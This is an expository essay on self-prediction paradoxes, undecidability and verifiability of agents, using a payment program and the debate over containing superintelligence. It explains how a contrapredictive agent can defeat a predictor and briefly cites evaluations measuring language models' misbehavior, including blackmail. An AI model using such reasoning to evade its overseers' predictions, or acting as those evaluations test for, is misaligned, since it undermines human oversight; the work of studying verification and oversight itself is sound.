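# Self-Prediction Paradoxes and the Limits of Verifying Another Agent's Behavior

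## What do prediction, verification and undecidability mean?

A self-prediction paradox arises when an agent learns a prediction of its own action before it acts. If the agent can respond by doing the opposite, any prediction that reaches it may turn out false, so no predictor is right about every agent in every situation. Verification is the attempt to establish, usually by proof, that a system will meet its specification, which is a precise statement of the wanted behavior. Both subjects grew out of the mathematical logic of the 1930s, and people often confuse them, concluding from the paradox or related theorems that nobody can verify what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do.

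Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that fundamental limits of computing make it impossible in principle to contain a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. Many popular summaries went further and presented the paper as showing that complex AI systems without unintended consequences are impossible, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Judging such claims requires knowing exactly which task is impossible, and for whom.

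### Agents as programs

The theorems discussed here are about programs, so to apply them we treat an agent as a program that takes an input and produces an action. The input might be sensor readings and the output a motor command, or both might be text, as with a language model. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) model AI systems this way in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. This simplification leaves out a lot, including the hardware and the people who act on the output, but it makes exact questions possible.

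Take a company's payment program, which reads an invoice and either sends a payment or does not:

```
read the invoice
if the supplier is not on the approved list, stop
if the amount is above $500, stop
send a payment for the amount
stop
```

The company's specification has one clause: the program never sends a payment above $500.

Proving that *no* program can do a certain job requires a definition of "program" that covers all of them. Turing gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square. A fixed table of rules then determines, from the current state and the square's contents, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine needs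 only two rules to fill a blank tape with alternating 0s and 1s: in state one, write 0, move right and enter state two; in state two, write 1, move right and enter state one.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, which no real computer has, so negative results about Turing machines are very strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, if a machine with unlimited memory and time cannot compute a function, no computer that anyone could build can compute it. Positive results are weaker, because a computation that is possible in theory may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Applying results about Turing machines to programs in general relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that for any step-by-step procedure, some Turing machine can carry it out. The thesis has no strict proof because it connects an informal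 idea to a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample.

Turing also showed how to write a machine's table of rules as a single number. The first example in his paper, a machine that prints 010101 endlessly, has a number of 47 digits. Another machine can take such a number as input, and Turing used this to design a universal machine. Given the description of any other machine, it looks up that machine's rules one by one and reproduces its steps. Much of what follows depends on this kind of simulation, because it lets a predictor that has an agent's code run the agent in advance, and also lets an agent run the predictor or a copy of itself.

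### Undecidable questions

A decision problem is a collection of yes-no questions of the same form, such as "is *n* a prime number?" for every *n*. A decision procedure is one algorithm that answers every question in the collection correctly and always finishes. If no such algorithm exists, the problem is undecidable. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. Turing's paper dealt with closely related problems, including one that suits the payment program well. He proved that no machine can take the description of an arbitrary machine and determine whether that machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0.

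"Undecidable" describes a whole collection of yes-or-no questions, never a single question in it. A particular program either halts on a particular input or doesn't, so one of two useless algorithms, "always answer yes" and "always answer no", gets it right. Alfonseca and colleagues note in their glossary that anyone can predict whether many programs halt, and that the halting result rules out only a method that works for every program.

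Most questions that matter for safety concern semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes. Syntactic properties depend on how the code is written. "Contains the number 500" is syntactic, and you can check it with a text search. "Never sends a payment above $500" is semantic, because two programs that respond identically to every invoice must either both have the property or both lack it, even if their code is different. Rice's theorem states that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.

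A semantic property depends only on a program's behavior, but a verifier usually has to examine the code to establish it, so the verifier's level of access makes a large difference. With white-box access, it can read the program's code or, for a neural network, the weights, which are the numbers set during training. With black-box access, it can only choose inputs and observe the outputs. Suppose an auditor with black-box access feeds the payment program ten thousand invoices and sees no payment above $500. The program might still contain a line that pays $9,000 to one supplier whose name the auditor never tried. An auditor with white-box access would find that line, at least in a program this short.

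### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier examines a program and either certifies that it has the property or declines to. A sound verifier never certifies a program that lacks the property, and a complete verifier certifies every program that has it. In *Soundness and Completeness*, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer points out that these terms mean nothing until someone has decided what counts as a violation. His example is a bank that blocks a traveler's genuine card purchase. The bank's check is incomplete as a defense against fraud, but it is unsound for the traveler, who sees the card as a way to pay whenever there is credit left. For the payment program, a violation is a payment above $500.

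It is trivial to make a verifier sound by rejecting every program, or complete by accepting every program. When a verifier can't be both, Meyer argues that it is generally better to sacrifice completeness, because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. But he warns that, in practice, programmers soon abandon a tool that buries its useful findings in false alarms.

A decision procedure would have to be sound and complete, and it would also have to finish every time. A search that runs a program on more and more invoices, for more and more steps, will find a payment above $500 if the program ever makes one. If the program never does, the search runs forever without confirming this, so it is not a decision procedure.

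### Four tasks

With these terms in place, "can anyone tell what the program will do?" breaks up into four tasks:

- **(a) Predict one action on a known input.** Will this program pay this invoice?
- **(b) Prove a property of one given program on all inputs.** Will this program stay within $500 whatever invoice arrives?
- **(c) Decide that property for every possible program.** Is there one procedure that takes any program at all and always reports correctly whether it stays within $500?
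- **(d) Choose, from many programs, one with a proof.** Can the company find a payment program that demonstrably stays within $500?

Task (c) is impossible. A program can run an arbitrary Turing machine and pay $501 if that machine ever prints a 0. A procedure that could tell, for each such program, whether it stays within the limit would also solve Turing's printing problem, which no procedure can solve. This does not imply that any of the other three tasks is impossible.

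Predicting a single action can be as simple as following the code. If the five-line program receives an invoice for $320 from an approved supplier, the invoice passes the supplier check and the amount check, and the program sends $320. The predictor needs the code, the exact input and enough time to run the program to its end. Time can be the obstacle. Suppose another program ignores its invoice and searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, paying $1,000 if it finds one. Predicting whether it will ever pay means settling Goldbach's conjecture, a problem that dates from 1742. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent either prediction. The second is difficult because of the number theory involved, and anyone with a proof of the conjecture could predict at once that the program will never pay.

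A property of a particular program can also be proved for all inputs. The five-line program has only one line that sends money, and that line runs only after the check on the previous line has stopped every invoice above $500. The amount does not change in between. This proves that no payment exceeds $500 for any of infinitely many possible invoices, without running the program on any of them. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Meyer reports that existing tools can soundly establish termination, the property in the halting problem, for very large classes of programs, particularly when programmers supply hints.

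Because task (c) is impossible, any proof system in which a computer can check the proofs and only true statements have them must miss some programs that stay within $500. If the system had a proof for every such program, one could decide the property for all programs by running two searches side by side, one through all possible proofs and the other through all invoices and running times for a violation. For any program, one of the searches would eventually succeed, and task (c) would be possible after all. Another system may have a proof for a program that this one misses. Turing made a similar observation about the infinite list of answers to one of his undecidable questions. As far as he knew, one could calculate as many entries as one liked, but "not by a uniform process", and sooner or later an essentially new method would be needed to calculate more. The theorem gives no reason to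 think that a particular program is among those a given system misses.

The company shopping for a payment program is in an even better position, because it can reject any program it doesn't understand. It could use a crude verifier that certifies a program only if the program checks the $500 limit immediately before every instruction to pay. The verifier would reject many harmless programs, but the company would lose nothing as long as at least one useful program passed. Melo and colleagues build their case around this kind of selection. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a given standard. They instead start with a finite set of components that provably meet the standard and combine them in ways that preserve it, which yields an infinite set of systems with the same guarantee. One of their small examples is an image classifier whose output should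 be a probability. A final step can force the output to lie between 0 and 1, so the designer doesn't have to rely on training to keep it there. A payment program could likewise end by reducing any larger amount to $500. Its other parts could then be as complicated as the company liked, provided that they had no other way to make payments.

People who choose only from provable programs may not find one that does what they need. This is unlikely to be a problem for paying invoices, but whether it is one for highly capable AI is the main point in dispute between Alfonseca and colleagues and CSER. Alfonseca and colleagues think that a superintelligence could not solve the problems people want it for under the necessary restrictions. CSER replies that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary programs. Turing had already noted the difference between deciding whether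 an arbitrary program has a property and choosing a program that provably has it. In a footnote he remarked that, although no general process identifies the machines that go on printing digits forever, "it is often possible to show" that whole classes of machines do.

None of the four tasks specifies who is doing the predicting, which can matter as much as the task. If the payment program is changed so that, before deciding on an invoice, it reads a forecast of its own decision and then does the opposite, every forecast it reads will be wrong, even though the program is still short and anyone can understand it completely. An outside observer is a predictor or verifier whose conclusions the program neither receives nor computes. An auditor in that position who knows which forecast the program has read can say exactly what it will do. The halting problem, by contrast, is undecidable even for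 an observer whose answers never reach the program in question. We therefore need to determine which limits apply to an agent that tries to predict itself, which apply to an outside observer, and which apply to both.

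## Why can an agent fail to predict its own next action?

The payment program that reads a forecast of its decision and then does the opposite is a contrapredictive agent, an agent built to do the opposite of any prediction of its action that it receives or computes. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduced the difficulty of predicting such an agent to a few short equations. Let A stand for the action, with A = 1 if the program pays an invoice and A = 0 if it doesn't. Let P stand for the prediction, also 0 or 1, which the predictor has to print on a slip of paper at a fixed time before the program acts. The prediction is correct if

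P = A.

Two conditions make this impossible. Under the revelation condition, the prediction reaches the agent before it acts. Under the contrapredictive condition, an agent that has received a prediction does the opposite, so A = not-P. Putting the two together, the predictor has to find a number for which

P = not-P,

and there isn't one. If the slip has a 0 on it, the program pays. If it has a 1, the program doesn't.

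Better information wouldn't help the agent predict its action. Rummens and Cuypers give the predictor perfectly precise data and as much computing power as it needs, and they assume a deterministic universe, in which the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. The prediction can fail even if the agent has no free will or mind. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box, which anyone could build, with a red light and a green light that flashes whichever color was not predicted.

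The predictor can also be part of the agent. Suppose the payment program contains a forecasting routine, and the program's last step is to run the routine on itself and do the opposite of what the routine predicts. The routine will be wrong about this program even if it is right about every other program in the company.

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, although Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that it isn't strictly a paradox. A predictor that is always right and a working device of this kind simply can't both exist in a world where the device receives the prediction. People have disagreed for more than seventy years about why they can't.

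### A short history

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics a predictor could not fully predict its own future. One of his reasons was that a physical machine cannot hold a complete and up-to-date description of itself. Another relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions unsettled. Popper imagined asking a predictor whether it would later be able to answer such a question. Rummens and Cuypers find neither argument convincing. They reply that the first is only about limited information, and that the second can be avoided by building a predictor that responds to mathematical questions with an error message, which is easy to predict.

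Donald MacKay, writing from 1960 on, considered a case in which scientists could calculate your next decision from the state of your brain. If you came to believe their result, your brain would no longer be in the state they had used for the calculation. MacKay concluded that your choice is "logically indeterminate" until you make it. Rummens and Cuypers argue that this goes too far, because on MacKay's account no statement about a future human action is true or false, even one that nobody tells you.

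*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) presented the version of the argument that set off most of the later debate. Scriven's agent can defeat a prediction without being told it. The agent knows what data the predictor has and has enough computing power to work out what they imply. If the data implied that the agent would choose a particular option, it would work this out and choose another. Scriven inferred that the data could not support any correct prediction, even a secret one, and called such predictions "unmakable."

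Lewis and Richardson replied the following year in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. Rummens and Cuypers count them among several critics who thought the outcome depended on speed. The predictor works out how the agent will respond to a first prediction and secretly makes a second. The agent then works out the second prediction and responds to that, so whoever calculates faster wins. In the version with the slip of paper, fixing the time of the announcement ends this race, because the agent only has to read one digit and reverse it. The objection is stronger against Scriven's own version, in which the agent must finish the predictor's entire calculation before acting, while the predictor may need to finish the agent's.

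### The halting proof

The standard proof that no program solves the halting problem works in much the same way as Scriven's argument. It is an example of diagonalization, a proof method that builds an object which consults a supposed universal method about itself and then does the opposite of the method's answer. Assume that someone has written a program `halts(program, input)` that always answers, correctly and in finite time, whether the given program eventually stops on the given input. Then anyone can write this:

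```
contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program) answers "yes"
        loop forever
    else
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own code, its first line calls `halts` to check whether `contrary` stops on that input. If `halts` returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns "no", `contrary` stops. Both answers are wrong, so no program can do what `halts` was supposed to do.

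Each part of the proof has a counterpart in the paradox:

| Halting proof | Paradox of predictability |
|---|---|
| `halts` | the predictor |
| its answer, "yes" or "no" | the prediction P |
| what `contrary` does when run on its own code | the action A |
| the call to `halts` inside `contrary` | the revelation condition |
| the two branches, which reverse the answer | the contrapredictive condition |

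The match is closest with Scriven's version, because nobody hands `contrary` a forecast. It computes the forecast itself.

The obvious candidate for `halts` runs the program it receives and answers "yes" when that program stops. Given `contrary` and its own code, it starts running `contrary`, which starts another copy of the candidate, which starts running `contrary` again, without end. The candidate never answers and `contrary` never stops. We can see this by following the nesting, but the candidate can't return the correct answer, "no", because then `contrary` would stop. An agent that tries to predict its next action by fully simulating itself has the same problem. The simulated agent also begins by simulating itself, so the simulation never reaches the action.

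A time limit prevents the endless nesting but not the error. If the candidate stops after a million steps and answers "no", `contrary` receives the answer and halts, so the candidate is wrong again.

### Embedding or undecidability?

Rummens and Cuypers trace the paradox to predictions being events in the world. They call a predictor embedded if it is part of the world it predicts, so that its predictions can affect what happens. In a deterministic world, the starting state and the laws fix both the prediction P and the action A, giving two equations for two unknowns. Requiring P to equal A adds a third equation, but both values are already fixed, so nothing guarantees that it holds. An observer outside the universe makes a separate prediction, P\*, which is a third unknown. There are then three equations for three unknowns, and the observer can always satisfy them by setting P\* equal to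 A.

A predictor can work out what an agent will do and still be unable to tell the agent without making the prediction wrong. If a predictor that finds no solution prints 0 by default, the slip reads 0 and the program pays, so A is 1. Anyone can work this out in advance, including the predictor. But the predictor still can't print 1, because the program would read the 1 and not pay.

Scriven's inference fails here too. He took the predictor's inability to produce a correct prediction as evidence that the data implied none. Rummens and Cuypers reply by distinguishing what the data imply from what a particular machine can infer from them and announce. The data may be complete and imply A = 1 throughout.

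Victor Gijsbers attributes the failure to the agent's ability to run the predictor's algorithm. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* reports Gijsbers's objection that an observer outside the universe who uses the same algorithm as the predictor inside will fail in the same place. On Gijsbers's account, if the agent can run that algorithm, Turing's proof applies, even if the prediction is not revealed and the predictor is not embedded in the universe. Takács sides with Gijsbers. Rummens replies that the paradox also arises in cases where everything remains decidable, and dismisses Gijsbers's example as too artificial to reveal much about people.

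Rummens seems to be right about where the paradox comes from. Ismael's box has two possible inputs and two possible outputs, so a table with two rows describes it completely, and every question about what it will do is decidable. Yet any prediction that someone feeds into it turns out false, so undecidability can't be the source of every case. But Gijsbers points out something the box doesn't show. An agent that can compute its predictor's conclusion can defeat the predictor even if the prediction stays secret. In both cases the agent does the opposite of what was predicted, but the box has to be given the prediction, while Gijsbers's agent works it out for itself. Keeping the prediction secret therefore works against the box but not against an agent that runs the same calculation as its predictor.

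From Gijsbers's argument, Takács draws the much stronger conclusion that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, even by an omniscient predictor. The halting proof doesn't support this, because it shows only that each predictor gets some program wrong. A different predictor may get the same program right. The original five-line payment program is deterministic, and predicting it takes a few seconds. Even a contrapredictive agent can't prove every predictor wrong at once. If one predictor announces that the program will pay and another announces that it won't, one of them will be right. Scriven also noticed that an agent can falsify at most one fewer prediction than it has options.

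Ismael gives two explanations for why a predictor might fail, and the second is more persuasive when the predictor faces a single device, such as a box on a table. The first is that no predictor inside the world could know everything needed to determine the future, even in a deterministic universe. A list of past events determines a later one only if the list is complete, since something missing from it might interfere, and a predictor could collect facts forever without learning that it had them all. This is a good reason to doubt that a perfect predictor of the whole universe could exist inside it, but it explains less about the box. Dorst makes a similar complaint about explanations based on imprecise measurement, because an engineer can build a device with enough tolerance that small errors don't matter. The predictor would then know everything relevant about the device except its own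 prediction. In the second explanation, Ismael argues that every route from the data to the event passes through that prediction, so the predictor would first have to predict what it is going to predict.

### When an announced prediction comes true

Most people can hear a prediction about what they will do and still do it. Takács describes an agent, Peter, who reads a computer's forecast of his decision on a monitor. Reading it changes the state of Peter's brain, and Takács concludes that Peter can never predict what he will do. But a changed brain may still produce the same decision. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears a prediction that he will help a neighbor repair a shed tomorrow, sees no good reason not to, and helps.

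What matters is how the action depends on the prediction. If an announcement P leads to the action f(P), then a correct announcement is one for which P = f(P). Mathematicians call this a fixed point of f. When there are only two possible actions, there are four possible ways to react:

- The program pays whatever the slip says. Announcing 1 is correct.
- The program refuses whatever the slip says. Announcing 0 is correct.
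- The program does what the slip says. Both announcements are correct.
- The program does the opposite of what the slip says. Neither announcement is correct.

With two options, three of the four possible reactions to a prediction have a fixed point. This suggests that Rummens and Cuypers are wrong to treat the third case as exceptional and to say that situations in which the action depends on the prediction generally have no solution. With *n* options, the fraction of reactions without a fixed point is ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ⁿ, which is 1/4 for two options, 8/27 for three, and never more than about 37 percent. These fractions are not probabilities, because agents don't pick their reactions at random. Still, an agent that no announcement can get right is a special case, because it has to respond to every possible prediction by doing something else.

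The first two cases are so common that we rarely notice them. Rummens and Cuypers remark that calculating Jupiter's orbit has some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but an astronomer can ignore it. Ismael gives the Oscars and the tides in New Zealand as further examples, and contrasts them with elections and stock markets, where people act on published forecasts.

In the third case, the predictor can't be wrong, and the evidence doesn't determine its answer. Ismael imagines asking a machine what answer it is about to give to this question. Whatever the machine displays is correct. Much of what people say about their own next action is similar. If someone announces "I'll take the train" and takes it because she said so, her prediction was true, but she didn't need evidence about herself to make it.

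In *Actions, predictions, and books of life*, Goldman (1968) asked whether a person could read a complete and accurate account of his own life and still live as it described. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Goldman thought that some deterministic universes could contain such a book. They agree but think it would be an unlikely coincidence, because every passage the person read would have to remain true after he reacted to it, and the book would be false if he even once felt contrary and acted against it.

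Some philosophers also argue that an agent should not try to predict a choice while it is still making it. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) describes a man named Adam who can take one or both of two boxes, each containing $10. A trustworthy stranger promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking both boxes is the rational choice, so Adam considers taking only one to earn the bonus. But taking one box to gain $100 would be rational, so it wouldn't earn the bonus, and taking both starts to look like the irrational choice. His reasoning never settles. Gaifman resolves this with a principle of acyclicity, which excludes the choice itself from the facts that the agent uses to make it. Under this principle, Adam should ignore the bonus and take both boxes. The principle supports a view that Gaifman credits to Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, that an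 agent deliberating between options should not assign probabilities to its own choice. If they are right, lacking a self-prediction is sometimes just part of making a decision. The rule applies only to the person deliberating, so a bystander can still predict that Adam will leave with $20.

### Smooth and abrupt reactions

Forecasts about large groups usually concern a share or a price instead of a yes-or-no action, which makes it much easier to find a forecast that remains correct after people hear it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, showed that a public prediction can account for people's reactions to it and still be exactly right if those reactions change continuously with the prediction.

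Suppose that announcing a turnout of *p* leads a share 0.7 − 0.4*p* of voters to turn out, because people who expect long lines are more likely to stay home. If the forecaster announces 60 percent, 46 percent vote. If the forecaster announces 40 percent, 54 percent vote. A correct announcement has to satisfy

*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*,

so 1.4*p* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.5. Announcing 50 percent brings out exactly 50 percent, even though every voter has heard the forecast and may have reacted to it.

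If turnout changes continuously with the announced forecast, at least one forecast will be accurate when announced, whatever the exact formula. Turnout can't be below an announcement of 0 percent or above an announcement of 100 percent. As the announcement rises from 0 to 100, turnout minus the announcement therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same guarantee for forecasts made up of several numbers.

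Scriven objected that real voters may not react continuously to a forecast. For example, 55 percent of voters might support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, but 10 percent of the electorate might support the candidate only as an underdog and switch sides if a forecast shows a win. The candidate then gets 55 percent if the pollster announces 50 percent or less, and 45 percent if the pollster announces more. Every possible forecast is wrong because the result jumps from 55 to 45 percent when the forecast passes 50. If only 3 percent of the electorate reacted this way, the pollster could correctly announce 52 percent. Scriven thought such jumps quite plausible because a forecast names a different winner once it passes 50 percent.

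The contrary payment program has the same kind of jump. Letting the predictor announce a probability doesn't help if the program pays whenever the announced probability of payment is below 0.5 and refuses otherwise. If the program instead used a random number generator to pay with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the announced probability, announcing 0.5 would be correct. Scriven seems to have missed this when he claimed that an agent can defeat statistical predictions as easily as exact ones. His example was an agent that, on hearing it will choose from a certain group of options *r* percent of the time, does so 100 − *r* percent of the time. This agent would fulfill a prediction of 50 percent, so it would need a rule with a jump to defeat every such prediction.

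Smoothness guarantees only that a correct announcement exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people would behave without a forecast and how they react to one, and Scriven observed that the public normally knows neither. But a single voter rich enough to repeat the poll could work out what the pollster would announce and vote to make the exact predicted count wrong.

### A sentence about its own probability

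An abrupt reaction can also arise inside a reasoner when it has to assign a probability to a statement about that same probability. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) studied reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them day by day as a slower process produces proofs. Each probability serves as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that computable logical inductors exist.

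For each day *n*, a technique of Gödel's yields a sentence that means "the logical inductor's probability for this sentence on day *n* is below 0.5". A perfectly accurate inductor would assign 1 to a true sentence and 0 to a false one, but assigning 1 makes this sentence false and assigning 0 makes it true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's probabilities for these sentences converge on 0.5 as *n* increases.

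If the price were 0.45 on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be true, and a trader could keep buying for 45 cents shares that turn out to be worth $1. If the price kept returning to 0.55, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for 55 cents. Neither can go on forever in a market that nobody can exploit, so the price must approach 0.5. To profit there as well, a trader would need to buy just below 0.5 and sell from 0.5 upward, because the sentence changes from true to false at 0.5. The definition of a logical inductor rules this out by allowing only strategies whose orders change continuously with the price. The construction then uses Brouwer's theorem, as in the election case, to find suitable prices.

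Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80 percent." If you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to think it is false, and vice versa. Your probability ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will measure it as above or below.

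A logical inductor is otherwise good at describing its own beliefs. It comes to know with near certainty whether its current probability for a sentence lies between two bounds, unless that probability is too near one of them. The margin for "too near" can shrink over time without reaching zero. This self-knowledge also explains why the inductor's probability for the paradoxical sentence ends up near 0.5. If the probability were clearly below 0.5, the inductor would be nearly certain that it was below 0.5. But that is what the sentence states, so the probability would have to be near 1. A probability clearly above 0.5 leads to the opposite contradiction. The probability must therefore lie in a narrow band around 0.5, where the inductor does not know it precisely.

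These guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their inductor may take a very long time to reach good probabilities, uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Whether a reasoner can trust its own future conclusions is a further problem, related to Löb's theorem. Suppose that the payment program pays on a given day exactly when a logical inductor's probability that it will pay is below 0.5. The inductor's forecasts will approach 0.5, which doesn't tell a supplier whether the money is coming. An agent that has to act can't settle near 0.5, because it must either pay or not pay. An auditor who can read that day's probability precisely enough to tell 0.4999 from 0.5001 can predict whether the program will pay.

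## Can a separate observer predict what the agent will do?

A contrapredictive agent can defeat a prediction only if it learns the prediction before acting. Aaronson (2013) makes this point in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, in reply to an imagined critic who is reassured that nobody can know their own choices in advance. He argues that Alice can predict Bob's choices even if self-reference stops Bob from predicting them himself. She needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has, and she must keep the prediction from him until he has acted.

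Alice can still show afterward that she knew what Bob would do. She can seal her prediction in an envelope for him to open once he has acted. Or she can use a cryptographic commitment, which means sending him the encrypted prediction and giving him the key later. Bob can't read the prediction without the key, and Alice can't change it after sending it.

Suppose the payment program does the opposite of any forecast it receives, and follows its ordinary rules if it receives none. An auditor who predicts that it will pay a $320 invoice from an approved supplier, but doesn't give the program her forecast, will be right because the ordinary rules approve that payment.

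Aaronson mainly asks whether physics could stop Alice from learning enough about Bob's brain to predict him, since quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown physical state. Digital programs lack this protection because anyone with white-box access can read, trace and copy them. Aaronson uses ordinary digital computers as his standard example of something an outsider can predict.

### How much computing power Alice needs

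Simulating a program on Turing's universal machine takes more steps than running it directly. Hennie and Stearns showed in 1966 that a machine with two tapes can reproduce *t* steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about *t* log *t* steps. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, reproducing a million steps takes about 20 million.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, states that programs can solve more problems when they have more time. For any reasonable time limit *t*(*n*) on inputs of length *n*, and any reasonable limit *g*(*n*) that grows faster than *t*(*n*) log *t*(*n*), some decision problem can be solved within *g*(*n*) steps but not within *t*(*n*).

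The proof uses diagonalization with a time limit. It constructs a program D that takes another program's code as input, runs that program on its own code for as long as *g*(*n*) allows, and then gives the opposite answer. If the other program always finishes within *t*(*n*) steps, D has time to complete the simulation and contradict it, provided the code is padded with enough blanks to make the input long. So no program that always finishes within *t*(*n*) steps can agree with D on every input. D always finishes, so the result limits fast prediction but doesn't show undecidability.

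In a footnote, Aaronson mentions a program that can simulate any *n*²-step program in *n*^2.0001 steps, and notes that the theorem rules out only simulations that take significantly fewer than *n*² steps. Alice's task is slightly harder than the exponent suggests, because the exponent describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. When *n* is a million, *n*^2.0001 is only 0.14 percent more than *n*², but the logarithmic overhead of simulation multiplies the number of steps by about 40. Alice can avoid this overhead if she owns the same kind of computer as Bob, because she can run a copy of his program directly in the same number of steps.

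An agent can defy a predictor by running it and doing the opposite, provided the agent has enough time to finish the run. Suppose the payment program has to decide within a million steps, and a predictor takes 900,000 steps to forecast its decision. An engineer with the predictor's code can build it into the payment program. The program then runs the predictor on its own code and the current invoice, and has 100,000 steps left to do the opposite of the forecast. The predictor is wrong about this program even if nobody shows the program its forecast. Defying any predictor it is given is harder, because the program has to simulate unfamiliar code. If simulating *t* steps takes about *t* log *t* steps, a million steps are enough only for a predictor that takes up to about 62,000.

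Now suppose the predictor simulates the program for its full million steps, which takes the predictor 20 million steps. The engineer builds this predictor into the program too. The program runs the predictor, which simulates the program, which runs the predictor again. Unlike in the halting proof, this nesting ends, because the program reaches its deadline with the predictor's calculation about 5 percent complete. It then has to fall back on some default, such as refusing to pay. Alice's copy of the predictor, which runs outside the program, keeps going until the simulated program runs out of time and refuses, so it correctly predicts a refusal.

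A single predictor can correctly predict every program with a million-step budget and a known input if it can run for about 20 million steps. No predictor that always finishes in appreciably fewer than a million steps can be right about all of these programs, but a predictor that fast may still be right about nearly any program people use. For example, if a program counts to 900,000 and then refuses every invoice, anyone who reads the code can predict the refusal without counting.

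### What a contrary agent needs

An agent can defeat a predictor by diagonalization only if it has access to the prediction, time to react to it, and a rule for doing the opposite.

If Bob has no access to Alice's prediction, the contradiction P = not-P never arises. But sealing the prediction in an envelope does not keep it from him if he is fast enough to run Alice's calculation himself.

An agent may know exactly how it would respond to a forecast but not have enough time to do so. It might read the forecast after the payment has gone out, or reach its deadline halfway through the calculation. It then takes its default action, which Alice can work out.

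An auditor can publish her prediction if she has read the agent's code and found that it ignores her conclusions. The original five-line payment program, for example, never looks at forecasts, so she could print her prediction on the invoice and still be right. If she suspects that the agent has a contrary rule, she has to keep her prediction secret or have more computing power than the agent.

An argument can easily omit these conditions. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, start with an agent that hears a prediction about itself. If the agent believes the prediction, it can act against it, and it can also act against any revised prediction that allows for this reaction. If it disbelieves a prediction that comes true, it is inconsistent, because it disbelieves a truth. They conclude that "there is no algorithm that can predict how an agent will behave."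 Their argument overlooks an agent that never hears the prediction, and so neither believes nor disbelieves it.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth also give a version of the halting proof, in which a program R runs a supposed universal predictor on its own code and then chooses the option that wasn't predicted. Like Takács's argument, this doesn't make any particular agent unpredictable, because a different predictor may be right about R. They go on to suggest that free will involves something uncomputable that sets conscious beings apart from automatons, but R is itself an automaton with a very short program. If the predictor runs forever when it receives R, as they infer, then R never chooses anything, and an outsider can predict that.

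### Timing, unknown inputs and leaks

Several practical objections to Aaronson's argument remain, and copying an agent's software answers some of them better than others.

One objection is that a prediction is useful only if it arrives before the act. If Alice and Bob start at the same moment on identical computers, Alice's full simulation of Bob will not finish before he does. She needs a faster computer, a shortcut or a head start. A head start is hard to get when Bob is human, but it can be trivial when he is software, because the company can pause the payment program, run a copy on the invoice, read the result, and then let the original continue. The objection still applies when the original can't wait, as with a program that has to brake a car.

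Alice may also not know what Bob will encounter, and copying him helps much less with this problem. An auditor can run a copy of the agent on any invoice she can write down, but she can't run it today on an invoice that a supplier will write tomorrow. The copy also needs the same random numbers and clock reading as the original, or the two may behave differently. If the agent exchanges messages with suppliers, its actions affect what it reads next, so she has to predict the suppliers too, and some of them may be trying to predict the agent or her.

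Running the right model on inputs that only resemble the real ones may be little help in predicting what it will do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often language models misbehaved or made mistakes under various conditions in nine evaluations. One of their methods for predicting these rates was to run the same model on newly generated scenarios that resembled the real ones. On average, the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relationship. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, in one evaluation that tested for behavior such as blackmail.

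Finally, Alice may give her prediction away by acting on it. Suppose she is a treasurer who secretly predicts that the program will pay a $400 invoice tomorrow, and she moves $400 into the account to cover it. If the program checks the balance before deciding, it can infer her prediction and refuse to pay. The revelation condition therefore holds even though nobody told the program the prediction.

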